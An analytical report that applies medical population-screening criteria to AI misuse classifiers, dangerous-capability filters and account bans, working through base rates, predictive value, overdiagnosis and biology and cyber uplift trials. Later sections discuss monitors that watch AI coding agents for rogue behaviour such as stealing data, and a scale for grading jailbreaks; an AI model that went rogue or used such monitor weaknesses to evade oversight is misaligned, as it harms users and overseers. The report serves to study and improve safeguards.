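# Applying Population Screening Criteria to AI Misuse Classifiers and Dangerous-Capability Filters

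## Medical screening criteria and the AI systems they could govern

In medicine, screening means testing people without symptoms to find the few who have a disease without knowing it, as mammograms do for breast cancer. Health services offer these tests to very large numbers of healthy people, but every test is sometimes wrong, and an error can lead to unnecessary treatment. Public health doctors have therefore spent some seventy years drawing up lists of requirements that a screening proposal should meet before testing begins. The best-known list, published in 1968, has ten items.

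Companies that run large AI models now do something similar to medical screening. They pass prompts and answers through misuse classifiers, which are automated systems that score text or accounts for signs of harmful use. They also use dangerous-capability filters, which means testing new models for dangerous abilities and using the results to decide who may have access to them and for what purposes. Doctors wrote the medical criteria for diseases such as cancer and diabetes, and some items make little sense outside a clinic. But most concern questions that arise whenever anybody tries to find something rare and harmful by testing everyone: how bad it is, how often the test is wrong, what happens to the people who test positive, and whether any of it helps.

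### A programme is more than a test

Screening is usually defined as "the presumptive identification of unrecognized disease or defect" by tests that staff can apply quickly. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), written for the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted this definition from an American conference of 1951. The identification is "presumptive" because a positive result means only that a person probably has the disease, and a doctor then has to confirm or rule out the diagnosis.

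WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide for health ministries, likens the test to a sieve and describes the programme around it as a pathway of seven steps. Staff identify who is eligible, invite and inform them, test them, refer the positives (and tell the negatives), diagnose, treat, and finally collect the outcomes, which is how missed cases come to light. In WHO's view, a programme works only if every step is in place. Even a very accurate test benefits no one if the clinic has no time to examine the people who test positive, or if no treatment helps them. An AI company that publishes only its classifier's error rates has described only the third step, testing.

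Screening also differs from ordinary medicine in who starts it. A patient with a lump goes to the doctor, whereas in screening the health service approaches someone who feels fine. *Towards responsible ctDNA-based multi-cancer screening*, a paper on the ethics of blood tests that look for many cancers at once, argues that the health service therefore needs strong evidence that testing does more good than harm for a significant share of those offered it. The paper sets aside cases where society's interests justifiably come first, such as controlling a pandemic. That exception is large for AI, because misuse screening mostly protects people other than the user. The general caution still applies, and the WHO guide quotes a blunt version of it from the screening specialists Angela Raffle and Muir Gray: "All screening programmes do harm. Some do good as well".

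### The ten principles of 1968

In plain words, Wilson and Jungner's list runs as follows.

1. The condition is an important health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities exist for diagnosing and treating the people who test positive.
4. The condition has a recognisable early stage, before symptoms or just as they begin.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. The people who are to take the test find it acceptable.
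7. Doctors understand the condition's natural history, meaning how it develops if nobody intervenes.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding cases, with diagnosis and treatment included, is in proportion to medical spending as a whole.
10. Case-finding goes on over time and is not a single campaign.

Wilson and Jungner's discussion of their list is at least as useful as the list itself. A rare condition can still count as "important". They thought phenylketonuria, a very rare inherited disorder, well worth screening for because the consequences are so serious if it is not found and treated soon after birth. They regarded treatment as perhaps the most important item on the list, since telling people about a condition that early treatment does not improve can harm them with no possible benefit. Their example was lung cancer. In at least one survey, patients whose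 tumours were found by mass X-ray did little better than patients who came in later with symptoms.

They also warned that once most doctors believe early treatment works, a trial that withholds it from a random half of patients looks unethical. Nobody then runs the trial, and beliefs about the treatment pass "into the realm of folklore". Anyone who switches on an AI safeguard first and plans to measure its effect later could face the same problem.

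Little of this was new in 1968. Schielen's *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34* (2025) traces the ten principles back through American work of the previous two decades. By 1952 American public health writers were warning that case-finding without provision for follow-up would fall into disrepute. Morton Levin's 1955 report on the 1951 conference listed ten criteria, eight of which resemble items on the later list. In 1957 M. S. Blumberg applied operations research to screening, asking how much a true positive is worth, how much harm a false positive does, and who has to do the diagnostic work. Max Wilson, a doctor at the British health ministry, toured the United States in 1962 on a WHO fellowship and talked to 97 people in the field. He presented the ten principles in their present order at an Oxford colloquium in July 1965. Schielen thinks Wilson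 wrote nearly all of the book, possibly all of it. Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist, worked mainly on laboratory automation.

Wilson and Jungner's list of ten criteria omits some good ideas from earlier writers. W. G. Smillie argued in 1952 that the 960 people in every 1,000 who go home believing they are well are a greater concern than the 40 whom the tests pick out. Blumberg noted that a missed case matters less if another round of testing will come soon and the disease moves slowly. The early American writers also wanted proof that screening reduced illness and death. Wilson and Jungner mention that demand a few pages before their list but do not include it in the criteria.

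### What later lists added

The UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme*, last updated in September 2022, makes up for that omission. It lists twenty items in five groups. The committee advises the governments of all four UK countries.

Three criteria concern the condition. It must be important and well understood, and health services should already have done what they affordably can to prevent it at the source. The third criterion deals with carriers of genetic mutations. Five concern the test, which should be simple, safe, precise and validated. The committee also asks for the distribution of test values in the target population, the cut-off score above which a case counts as positive, and the policy for investigating positives. Two concern the intervention. There must be evidence that acting early gives better outcomes than usual care, and the committee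 rejects any programme that offers no prospect of benefit to the person screened.

The next four items cover the programme as a whole. The committee requires high-quality randomised trials that show fewer deaths or less illness. Benefits must outweigh harms, including false positives and overdiagnosis (correctly finding a condition that would never have caused trouble). The programme must also be acceptable to professionals and the public, and good value for money. The remaining six items cover implementation. They require enough staff, quality standards, honest information for participants, and a check that no other way of managing the condition would work as well for less money. Under the twentieth item, planners should expect public pressure to test more people, more often and with a more sensitive test, and should be able to defend their response scientifically.

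Many other bodies also wrote lists of screening principles. In *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process*, Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues (2018) found 41 such lists, each with 5 to 23 items, containing 367 distinct principles in all. They reduced these to twelve and showed them to a panel of international screening experts, eighteen in the first round and twelve in the second, who named no gaps. Three of the twelve principles concern the disease, three the test and intervention, and six the programme or the health system around it.

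Over fifty years, screening principles have shifted towards the programme or system. Only three of Wilson and Jungner's ten principles deal with it, against 46% of all the principles in the review by Dobrow and colleagues. Three of the review's consolidated principles on programmes have no counterpart in the 1968 list: the ethics and acceptability of the programme, the balance of its benefits and harms, and the management of its quality. Dobrow and colleagues also warn, in terms that apply equally to AI, that a decision-maker who insists on high-quality evidence can easily neglect the programme. Evidence about diseases and tests tends to come from good experiments and observational studies, while evidence about programmes is thinner and depends more on local context.

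None of these lists is beyond question. Wilson and Jungner called their points principles "for ease of description rather than from dogma", although Forman and colleagues, in *Screening criteria* (2013), complain that many commentators treat the list with almost biblical reverence. *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases* distinguishes between principles, which state core values such as having a suitable test, and criteria, which specify what meeting a principle requires in practice and differ between countries. So a principle may apply to AI even where the British criterion for it does not.

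### Reading a test result

Every later argument about accuracy depends on a small table, which Wilson and Jungner illustrate with a blood test for anaemia in 100 people, 20 of whom are anaemic. The test counts anyone with less than 12 grams of haemoglobin per 100 millilitres of blood as positive.

| | Anaemic | Not anaemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 19 true positives | 10 false positives | 29 |
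| Test negative | 1 false negative | 70 true negatives | 71 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test catches, 19 of 20, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears, 70 of 80, or about 88%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it wrongly flags, 10 of 80, or about 12%. The base rate, which doctors also call prevalence, is the share of everyone tested who has the condition, here 20%. The flag rate is the share who test positive, rightly or wrongly, here 29%. Positive predictive value, the number that matters to someone who tests positive, is the share of positive results that are correct, 19 of 29, or about 66%.

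Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. At 10 grams instead of 12, the same blood test produces only 2 false positives, but it misses 5 of the 20 anaemic people instead of 1. Sensitivity drops to 75% and specificity rises to about 98%. No cut-off eliminates both errors, so choosing one requires a value judgment about which error is worse.

Positive predictive value also depends on who takes the test. Suppose 1,000 people take it at the 12-gram cut-off and still only 20 are anaemic. Sensitivity and specificity don't change, but there are now 19 true positives and roughly 120 false ones, so about 13% of positive results are correct.

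The table rests on two assumptions. The first is that everyone has been properly examined, including the people who tested negative, which rarely happens outside a research study. The second is that having the condition and not having it are different states. Wilson and Jungner point out that blood pressure and blood sugar seem to vary smoothly across a population, with the sick at one end and a large borderline group beside them. In such cases the cut-off itself defines who is ill, so sensitivity and specificity have, strictly speaking, no meaning. They remain useful in practice because most tests measure the disease only indirectly. The harmfulness of a request for laboratory advice seems to be a matter of degree, much more like high blood pressure than like phenylketonuria, which a person either has or doesn't have.

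### What AI companies screen

AI companies screen exchanges, user accounts and models.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes automated checks on every request to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The classifiers flag offensive cybersecurity, much of the biology that Anthropic considers dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful ends), and a narrow set of tasks in building large language models. A flagged request usually goes to a less capable Claude model, a step known as fallback, and the user sees a notice. The checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Checking every request is mass screening in Wilson and Jungner's terms, because there is no selection of who gets tested.

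Accounts are a different unit of screening because suspicion attaches to a person or group and builds up over many messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the company banned a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. By October 2025 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks in about twenty months, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Some of this work is not screening. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, so it is closer to diagnosing a patient who comes in with a symptom. A count of banned networks is therefore poor evidence of what routine screening finds.

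Models also go through tests before release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that capability assessments found Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning abilities the person could not get elsewhere. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which is identical apart from the limits on Fable, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic had given only a strictly limited group of users access to Mythos Preview, the forerunner of both models.

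The Fable case also shows how the layers connect. The model tested positive for a dangerous ability, and the "treatment" was to screen every exchange with it, so an error in the model test also affects the screening of exchanges. If the assessment overstated the danger, every biologist whom the classifier turned away bore the consequences. If it had missed the danger, the classifier might not have been in place.

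### From medical criteria to questions about AI

Of several works close to this subject, the closest is Vera Wilde's essay *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?*, on the blog wildetruth. Wilde treats polygraphs, mammography, mass screening for misinformation and Chat Control (the European proposal to scan private messages) as one mathematical problem, in which false positives far outnumber true ones whenever the thing sought is rare. The essay does not use the screening criteria, and its argument is mostly about accuracy, so it leaves out much of what the later medical lists cover.

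*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that try to predict a model's unethical actions before it carries them out, also uses positive predictive value. It scores each monitor at an assumed base rate of 8%, and no monitor combined a positive predictive value of at least 70% with a miss rate of 25% or less. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has a framework for judging how likely a given misuse of AI is, based on evidence ranging from whether a system is capable of it to whether anyone has been observed doing it. This is relevant to the first medical criterion, but CSET leaves the assessment of severity to others, and likelihood alone does not determine whether screening is justified. Medical screening bodies have also considered AI as a test for patients. The UK National Screening Committee's *Safety first approach to AI in screening* (2021) describes a task group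 that the committee set up after a proposal to let an AI system classify images in the NHS programme for diabetic eye disease.

Nobody seems to have applied the full set of medical criteria to AI misuse screening. The pairing below follows the five British groups, but the questions are original to this report. "Target condition" means whatever the test is meant to find, whether a harmful request, a user with harmful intent, or a dangerous model.

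| Group of criteria | Question for AI screening |
|---|---|
| Condition | What exactly is the target condition, how common is it, and how often would it end in harm if nobody stepped in? |
| Test | At the real base rate, what share of flags are correct, and who chose the cut-off? |
| Intervention | Does a refusal, a fallback, a ban or a withheld model prevent harm, or does the user get the same help elsewhere? |
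| Programme | Is there evidence of less harm in the world, and does it outweigh the legitimate work that the screening blocks? |
| Implementation | Are there enough reviewers, does anyone look for missed cases, what do users know about the screening, and who answers the pressure to widen it? |

The screening questions vary in importance across the three things that companies screen: exchanges, models and accounts. Base rates matter a great deal for exchanges, which are so numerous that even a tiny false positive rate wrongly blocks many users. They matter much less for models, since a company releases only a handful a year and can study each one for weeks. For accounts, the main difficulty is intervention, because a banned scammer can open another account, whereas a patient has no reason to evade treatment.

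## What the classifier looks for, and how often it would lead to harm

Under Wilson and Jungner's seventh principle, doctors should understand a condition's natural history, "including development from latent to declared disease". In the latent stage, a person has the disease but no symptoms. The closest equivalent in AI misuse is the period between someone asking a model for dangerous help and any harm occurring. Most such requests presumably never lead to harm. To judge whether blocking them does any good, a company needs to define what counts as a case, then roughly estimate how many requests would have led to harm.

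### Four possible target conditions

A misuse classifier could detect a forbidden topic, such as smallpox, or a harmful request, meaning one whose answer would help somebody do serious damage. It could also detect a user's harmful intention or predict a harmful outcome, such as a theft or an outbreak.

A request can be dangerous to answer without being malicious, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a user asks which genes help a certain poxvirus escape the immune system, and a good answer would help an attacker. A vaccine researcher might ask this to weaken the virus, a student to pass an exam, and an attacker to make the virus worse.

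| Target condition | Vaccine researcher | Student | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden topic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful intention | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful outcome | Only through an accident | Almost certainly not | Only if the attack succeeds |

A question can raise a forbidden topic without asking for anything harmful, as when someone asks when smallpox died out. Biosecurity specialists know this problem well, because governments have long regulated dangerous biology through lists of named pathogens. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues advise against basing tests of AI models on such lists. A list is easy to follow, but it can give false reassurance and works poorly for new threats that combine parts of several organisms. Pannu and colleagues would rather assess what a model enables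 people to do, such as making a pathogen spread more easily.

Anthropic has tried both approaches. At launch, it blocked nearly all biology on Fable 5, which was close to a topic filter. The classifiers on its other models seem narrower, judging by *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These classifiers blocked a grant application for experiments to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. They allowed another application, on how poxviruses evade the immune system, because it was explicitly about weakening the virus. Anthropic concedes that the same knowledge is equally useful to someone who wants to strengthen the virus.

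Intention is harder to detect. Anthropic points out that openly malicious users are often not very sophisticated, since a capable attacker would hide their malice. The user's own intention may also be the wrong one to look for. Most of the thousands of researchers employed by the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

Harm can come even from exchanges that contain no harmful request. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human, and in two weeks of April 2026 they chatted with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play product. Neither the deception nor the way the studio made money from it was visible in any single exchange, so a classifier that checks one exchange at a time could not detect them.

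### Anthropic's cyber categories as a case definition

Doctors who set up a screening programme write a case definition, the criteria for having the disease. The most detailed public equivalent for AI misuse may be Anthropic's list for the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
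| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's systems to test them, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until the company can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

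These categories don't divide requests by topic or intention. Writing malware and analyzing it are at opposite ends of the table. Anthropic says that whether work in the high-risk category is legitimate or harmful depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The classifiers can't reliably determine that, so the company aims to block the whole category. Even some prohibited items, such as techniques for evading security software, are part of defenders' regular work.

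The categories grade each request by what would happen on average if the model answered everyone who made it, not by who is asking. Anthropic prohibits an action when it would help attackers far more than defenders. That seems a sensible case definition when the company can't see who is typing. But if the classifier blocks a security tester who has a signed contract, it has correctly detected a high-risk request while misclassifying the tester as an attacker. An error rate for such a classifier therefore means very little unless the company says whether it is counting high-risk requests or malicious users.

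The definition of what the classifier looks for also changes over time. Whether a growth is a tumour doesn't depend on what equipment other hospitals have, but finding a software flaw drops from high-risk to low-risk once other widely available models can find it too. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. Its draft scale for grading jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have scored as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Detection figures from a year ago may therefore describe a condition that the company no longer screens for.

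### Correct detections that help nobody

A classifier that a company builds to detect harmful requests could do so without a single mistake and still do almost no good. Screening for a childhood cancer shows how this can happen.

Japanese doctors began screening infants for neuroblastoma, a tumour of immature nerve cells, in the 1970s. The disease seemed ideal for screening because about 90% of children who come to a doctor with it have substances in their urine that indicate it, and doctors cure about 90% of those diagnosed before 18 months of age. Survival seemed to improve. But survival is the share of diagnosed children who live, so it rises whenever doctors diagnose more harmless tumours, even if screening saves nobody. Woods (2021) explains in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* that only the death rate from the disease in the whole population can show whether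 screening saves lives.

Researchers in Quebec offered the test to all babies born over five years, about 500,000 of them, and compared the province with areas that did not screen. They expected 54.5 cases and found 118. The number of cases in older children did not fall, though it should have if screening had merely found dangerous tumours sooner, and advanced disease was as common as before. Deaths by the age of nine were 4.8 per 100,000 children in Quebec and 3.3 to 5.3 in the comparison areas. A German trial screened children at one year of age in six of the country's sixteen states. Diagnoses also doubled there, and deaths hardly differed, at 3.5 per 100,000 births with screening and 3.8 without. Japan stopped its national programme in 2003, partly over concerns about overdiagnosis, according to *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality*.

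The extra children the urine test identified really did have neuroblastoma, but in most of them the tumour would have shrunk on its own or responded to mild treatment later. Doctors knew this could happen but badly underestimated how often. Carlsen (1990), in *How frequent is spontaneous remission of neuroblastomas?*, found documented spontaneous remission in under 2% of Danish patients between 1943 and 1980, though he warned that the true figure might be higher. Such remissions are hard to document because a tumour that disappears before anybody notices it never enters the records.

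The AI counterpart of overdiagnosis is a correctly flagged request that would never have led to harm. A teenager who asks for a nerve gas recipe to see how the model reacts has made a harmful request, so the flag is right, but blocking it protects nobody. This is different from a false positive, such as a flag on a chemistry teacher's question about pesticides. A company can reduce false positives with a better classifier, but even a perfect one would still flag requests like the teenager's.

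The company also cannot identify the overdiagnosed cases afterwards, because once a classifier has blocked a request, nobody can find out what the user would have done with the answer. Similarly, the researchers in Quebec found about 63 excess diagnoses by comparing populations, but nobody could tell which children had been treated unnecessarily.

In Woods's account of why screening failed, the tests were best at finding the least dangerous tumours. They tended to miss the dangerous ones, which grew too fast between tests or did not release the substances the tests looked for. Some dangerous tumours also resisted treatment even when small. A misuse classifier may have the same bias if curious and careless users ask openly while serious attackers disguise their requests. The number of blocked requests could then grow every year without any change in the number of attacks.

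Overdiagnosis normally does less harm to an AI user, who loses an answer, than it did to the infants, who went through surgery or chemotherapy. An AI company can therefore tolerate much more overdiagnosis than a children's hospital can, but it still needs some idea of how much there is.

### The chance that a case ends in harm

A true case has some chance, q, of ending in harm if nobody stops it. If q is 1 in 1,000 and a classifier stops 5,000 true cases, it prevents about 5 harms at best, and the other 4,995 cases are overdiagnosis. If q is 1 in 5, the same classifier prevents up to about 1,000 harms.

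The value of q depends heavily on the target condition. It must be tiny for people who mention smallpox, larger for people who make a harmful request, and larger still for people who mean harm. It also depends on whether we count projects or messages. One researcher in Anthropic's biology cases exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a single project. If that project had ended in disaster, it would have been one harm per project but a tiny fraction of a harm per message.

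For a request to end in harm, the user has to go on to make an attempt, and the attempt has to succeed. Let t be the share of true cases in which the user really tries, and s the share of those attempts that succeed with the model's help. Then

q = t × s.

Some attempts would succeed without the model, because the attacker could use the internet, a textbook or a rival company's model. Let s₀ be the success rate without the model. If refusals don't deter anyone from trying, a perfect block prevents only t × (s − s₀) harms per true case, which may be far less than q.

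Researchers estimate the difference between s and s₀ with uplift trials, in which some participants get an AI model and others do not. These trials can't measure t, because the researchers recruit the participants and assign them the task.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, offer a useful way to sort the evidence. (This is the full version of the CSET framework on the likelihood of misuse.) They distinguish three stages:

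- **Plausibility:** can the system do the harmful thing at all?
- **Performance:** how well does it do it, compared with the other tools an attacker could use?
- **Observed use:** do people actually use it for this, and if so who, for what exactly, and how often?

In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew attention from politicians and journalists, but nobody had compared the chatbot with Google, so it showed only that harm was plausible. Even good performance by a chatbot doesn't show how often it would lead to harm, because experts are poor at guessing what attackers will do. In the 1980s, American analysts feared that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would break into US networks. The threat turned out to be criminals who used encryption to hide from the police.

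Performance tests provide evidence about s and s₀ in the formula. Only observed use provides evidence about t, and that evidence is weak. Goldstein and Sastry note that many cases go undetected, that undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones, and that attackers who ignored last year's model may adopt the next one.

#### Biological weapons

For biology, there are many performance tests but very little observed use. Early trials found little benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. It also cites an exercise by the research organisation RAND that had a similar result.

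*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best trial so far, which took place in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

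The trial had too few successes to detect even a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

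Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice in a task where participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA before doing any practical work. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had picked the right pieces, but only 29 had used them with the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the practical step may have been much less of an obstacle than many readers thought when they concluded that beginners fail because they lack practical skill, which no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The value of s from 2025 is therefore probably too low for today's models, though only a new trial could show by how much.

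Results are already different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. However, the groups were small (10 people without a scientific background and 47 with one), and answering questions about virology falls far short of producing a virus.

Planning an attack lies in between. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial at Amazon in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned without a model, some planned with one, and some wrote a plan first and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The experts sometimes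 rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons.

The comparison group is also changing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either the new model Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This kind of comparison is the right one for deciding whether to release another model, because each capable model already available raises s₀, but it provides little evidence of how dangerous either model is.

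In September 2026, Anthropic published five biology cases from observed use. All five involved working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody could determine from the five cases whether the research had any link to a weapons programme. Some of the scientists had disguised their connections to reach Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. They may have been doing secret weapons work, or may simply have wanted the best tools.

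So t for biology is unknown and probably very small, and s is uncertain and probably rising. Any estimate of q could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

#### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have already caused harm. Anthropic describes criminals who used Claude while stealing more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage obtained more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

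The natural history also differs between biological and cyber misuse. A biological attacker who gets a useful answer still faces months of laboratory work, and can fail or give up at any point. In many of the cyber cases, Claude carried out parts of the attack itself, so the request was already an attempted attack. One intrusion went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Such a case has almost no latent stage, and q must be high for requests of this type.

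Even here, nobody can calculate this value, because Anthropic chose these cases for being notable, warns that they are not typical misuse, and hasn't said how many similar requests came to nothing. The value surely also differs between Anthropic's own categories. Someone who asks for working ransomware is quite likely to be a criminal, whereas most people who ask for help breaking into a test system are probably doing their jobs. Anthropic also believes AI now lets individuals run campaigns that needed whole teams a year earlier. That is a plausible reading of the cases, but there was no comparison group, so the size of s − s₀ remains a matter of judgment.

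#### Personal violence

Public evidence seems to be thinnest on violence between individuals. Anthropic's report covers seven areas of harm, from influence operations to conventional weapons, but not this one. An uplift trial wouldn't help here, because a person needs no instructions to attack somebody with a knife. If s and s₀ are nearly equal, withholding an answer prevents almost no harm, and screening can help only if it leads somebody to intervene. How often harm follows then depends mainly on t. People write about killing in novels, in anger and in despair, and very few of them go on to do it. It does happen, as in the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026, months after OpenAI had banned the attacker's account, but we can't estimate a rate from a single case.

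### Whether to screen before q is known

A strict reading of the medical criterion rules out screening for a condition whose natural history nobody understands. The history of neuroblastoma screening supports this reading. Some North American doctors wanted to introduce the test everywhere without first finding out whether it worked. According to Woods, the decision to run a proper study instead spared an estimated 9,200 children in the United States and Canada unnecessary treatment. A company that screens every conversation for biological misuse with no estimate of q is doing what those doctors proposed.

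The obvious reply is that neuroblastoma isn't contagious. If the test had worked after all, some children in the comparison areas would have died because of the delay, which would have been terrible but limited. A pandemic has no such limit, and the first case from which anyone could learn q might be the pandemic itself. For similar reasons, Pannu and colleagues want tests of AI models to focus first on pathogens that could cause pandemics, ahead of toxins and other agents that don't spread. If one true case in a million led to an outbreak that killed a million people, each true case would cause one death on average, and that would justify blocking a great many curious students.

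This reply is right about pandemics, but without limits the same reasoning could justify any filter, because anyone can multiply an invented probability by a large enough disaster. It is also no evidence that the filter works, and a classifier that catches only careless users would leave most of the danger in place.

It makes more sense to treat catastrophic misuse as a narrow exception, with a duty to keep measuring. Anthropic comes close to this position. It says its evaluations clearly showed that models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology. It cannot give that assurance for its current models, so it has tightened the safeguards as a precaution. That is a reasonable ground for screening now, but a poor one for screening indefinitely without better evidence. Researchers can gather much of that evidence without waiting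 for an attack. Hong's team measured practical skill with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, and others could repeat the trial with each new generation of models.

The exception does not cover most cybercrime, because attacks are frequent, victims notice many of them, and companies can investigate the accounts behind them. An AI company could take a random sample of accounts that its monitoring had flagged but not yet stopped, investigate each one, and publish how many belonged to criminals, security professionals and people who were merely curious. This would provide a rate, though not an exact value for q, in place of a collection of striking cases.

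## How much a flag tells you when misuse is rare

Suppose a company has settled what counts as a case. How often its flags are right then depends on three numbers: the base rate π, the sensitivity Se and the false positive rate FPR. True flags make up a share π × Se of everything screened, and false flags make up (1 − π) × FPR. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right, is therefore:

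PPV = (π × Se) / (π × Se + (1 − π) × FPR)

Consider a hypothetical service that handles 100 million exchanges a day, 100 of them dangerous. Its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. Every day it raises 90 true flags and about 50,000 false ones, so its PPV is 90 / 50,090, or about 0.18%. A reviewer checking the flagged exchanges would read more than 500 harmless ones for every dangerous one.

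This is still a very good classifier, because a flag raises the chance that an exchange is dangerous from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 557. That increase of roughly 1,800 times matches the classifier's likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, calculates that if 1% of people are true cases, the ratio must be at least 99 for flags to be right at least half the time. If one exchange in a million is a true case, the ratio must be about a million, and the imaginary service would have to cut its false flags from 50,000 a day to 90.

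Better sensitivity would hardly improve the PPV. If the classifier caught all 100 dangerous exchanges, its PPV would rise only to 0.20%, whereas halving the false positive rate would nearly double the current PPV. The base rate matters most, as the same classifier's PPV at five different base rates shows.

| Dangerous exchanges per 100 million | True flags | False flags (about) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
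| 100 | 90 | 50,000 | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 50,000 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 50,000 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 49,500 | 95% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to a real service, and the companies may not know either. The answer also depends on what counts as a case. The same flags have a higher PPV if every harmful request counts than if only those from malicious users do.

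### Published values assume that misuse is common

Researchers who do report a PPV tend to pick a base rate near the bottom of that table or beyond it. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested monitors that watch AI coding agents for rogue behaviour such as stealing data. Their best monitor, a language model that judges each step, had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. Felicia and colleagues report a PPV of 0.60, assuming that 8.1% of runs are rogue. With a base rate of 0.1%, the formula gives

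(0.954 × 0.001) / (0.954 × 0.001 + 0.056 × 0.999) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7%. The monitor would raise some 59 false alarms for every true one.

The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in the team's own test set. Felicia and colleagues call it conservative because other benchmarks report much higher failure rates, but those benchmarks were designed to provoke failures. The false positive rate is also uncertain because it comes from 6 false alarms in 108 clean runs. That is compatible with a true rate from about 2.6% to 11.6%, which would put the PPV between roughly 0.8% and 3.6%. Ordinary work might set off fewer alarms, though, because each clean run had the same task as a rogue one. The 8% in *PreAct-Bench* is similarly weak because it is a rate of malicious queries from users, which the paper uses as the closest available proxy for misbehaviour by models.

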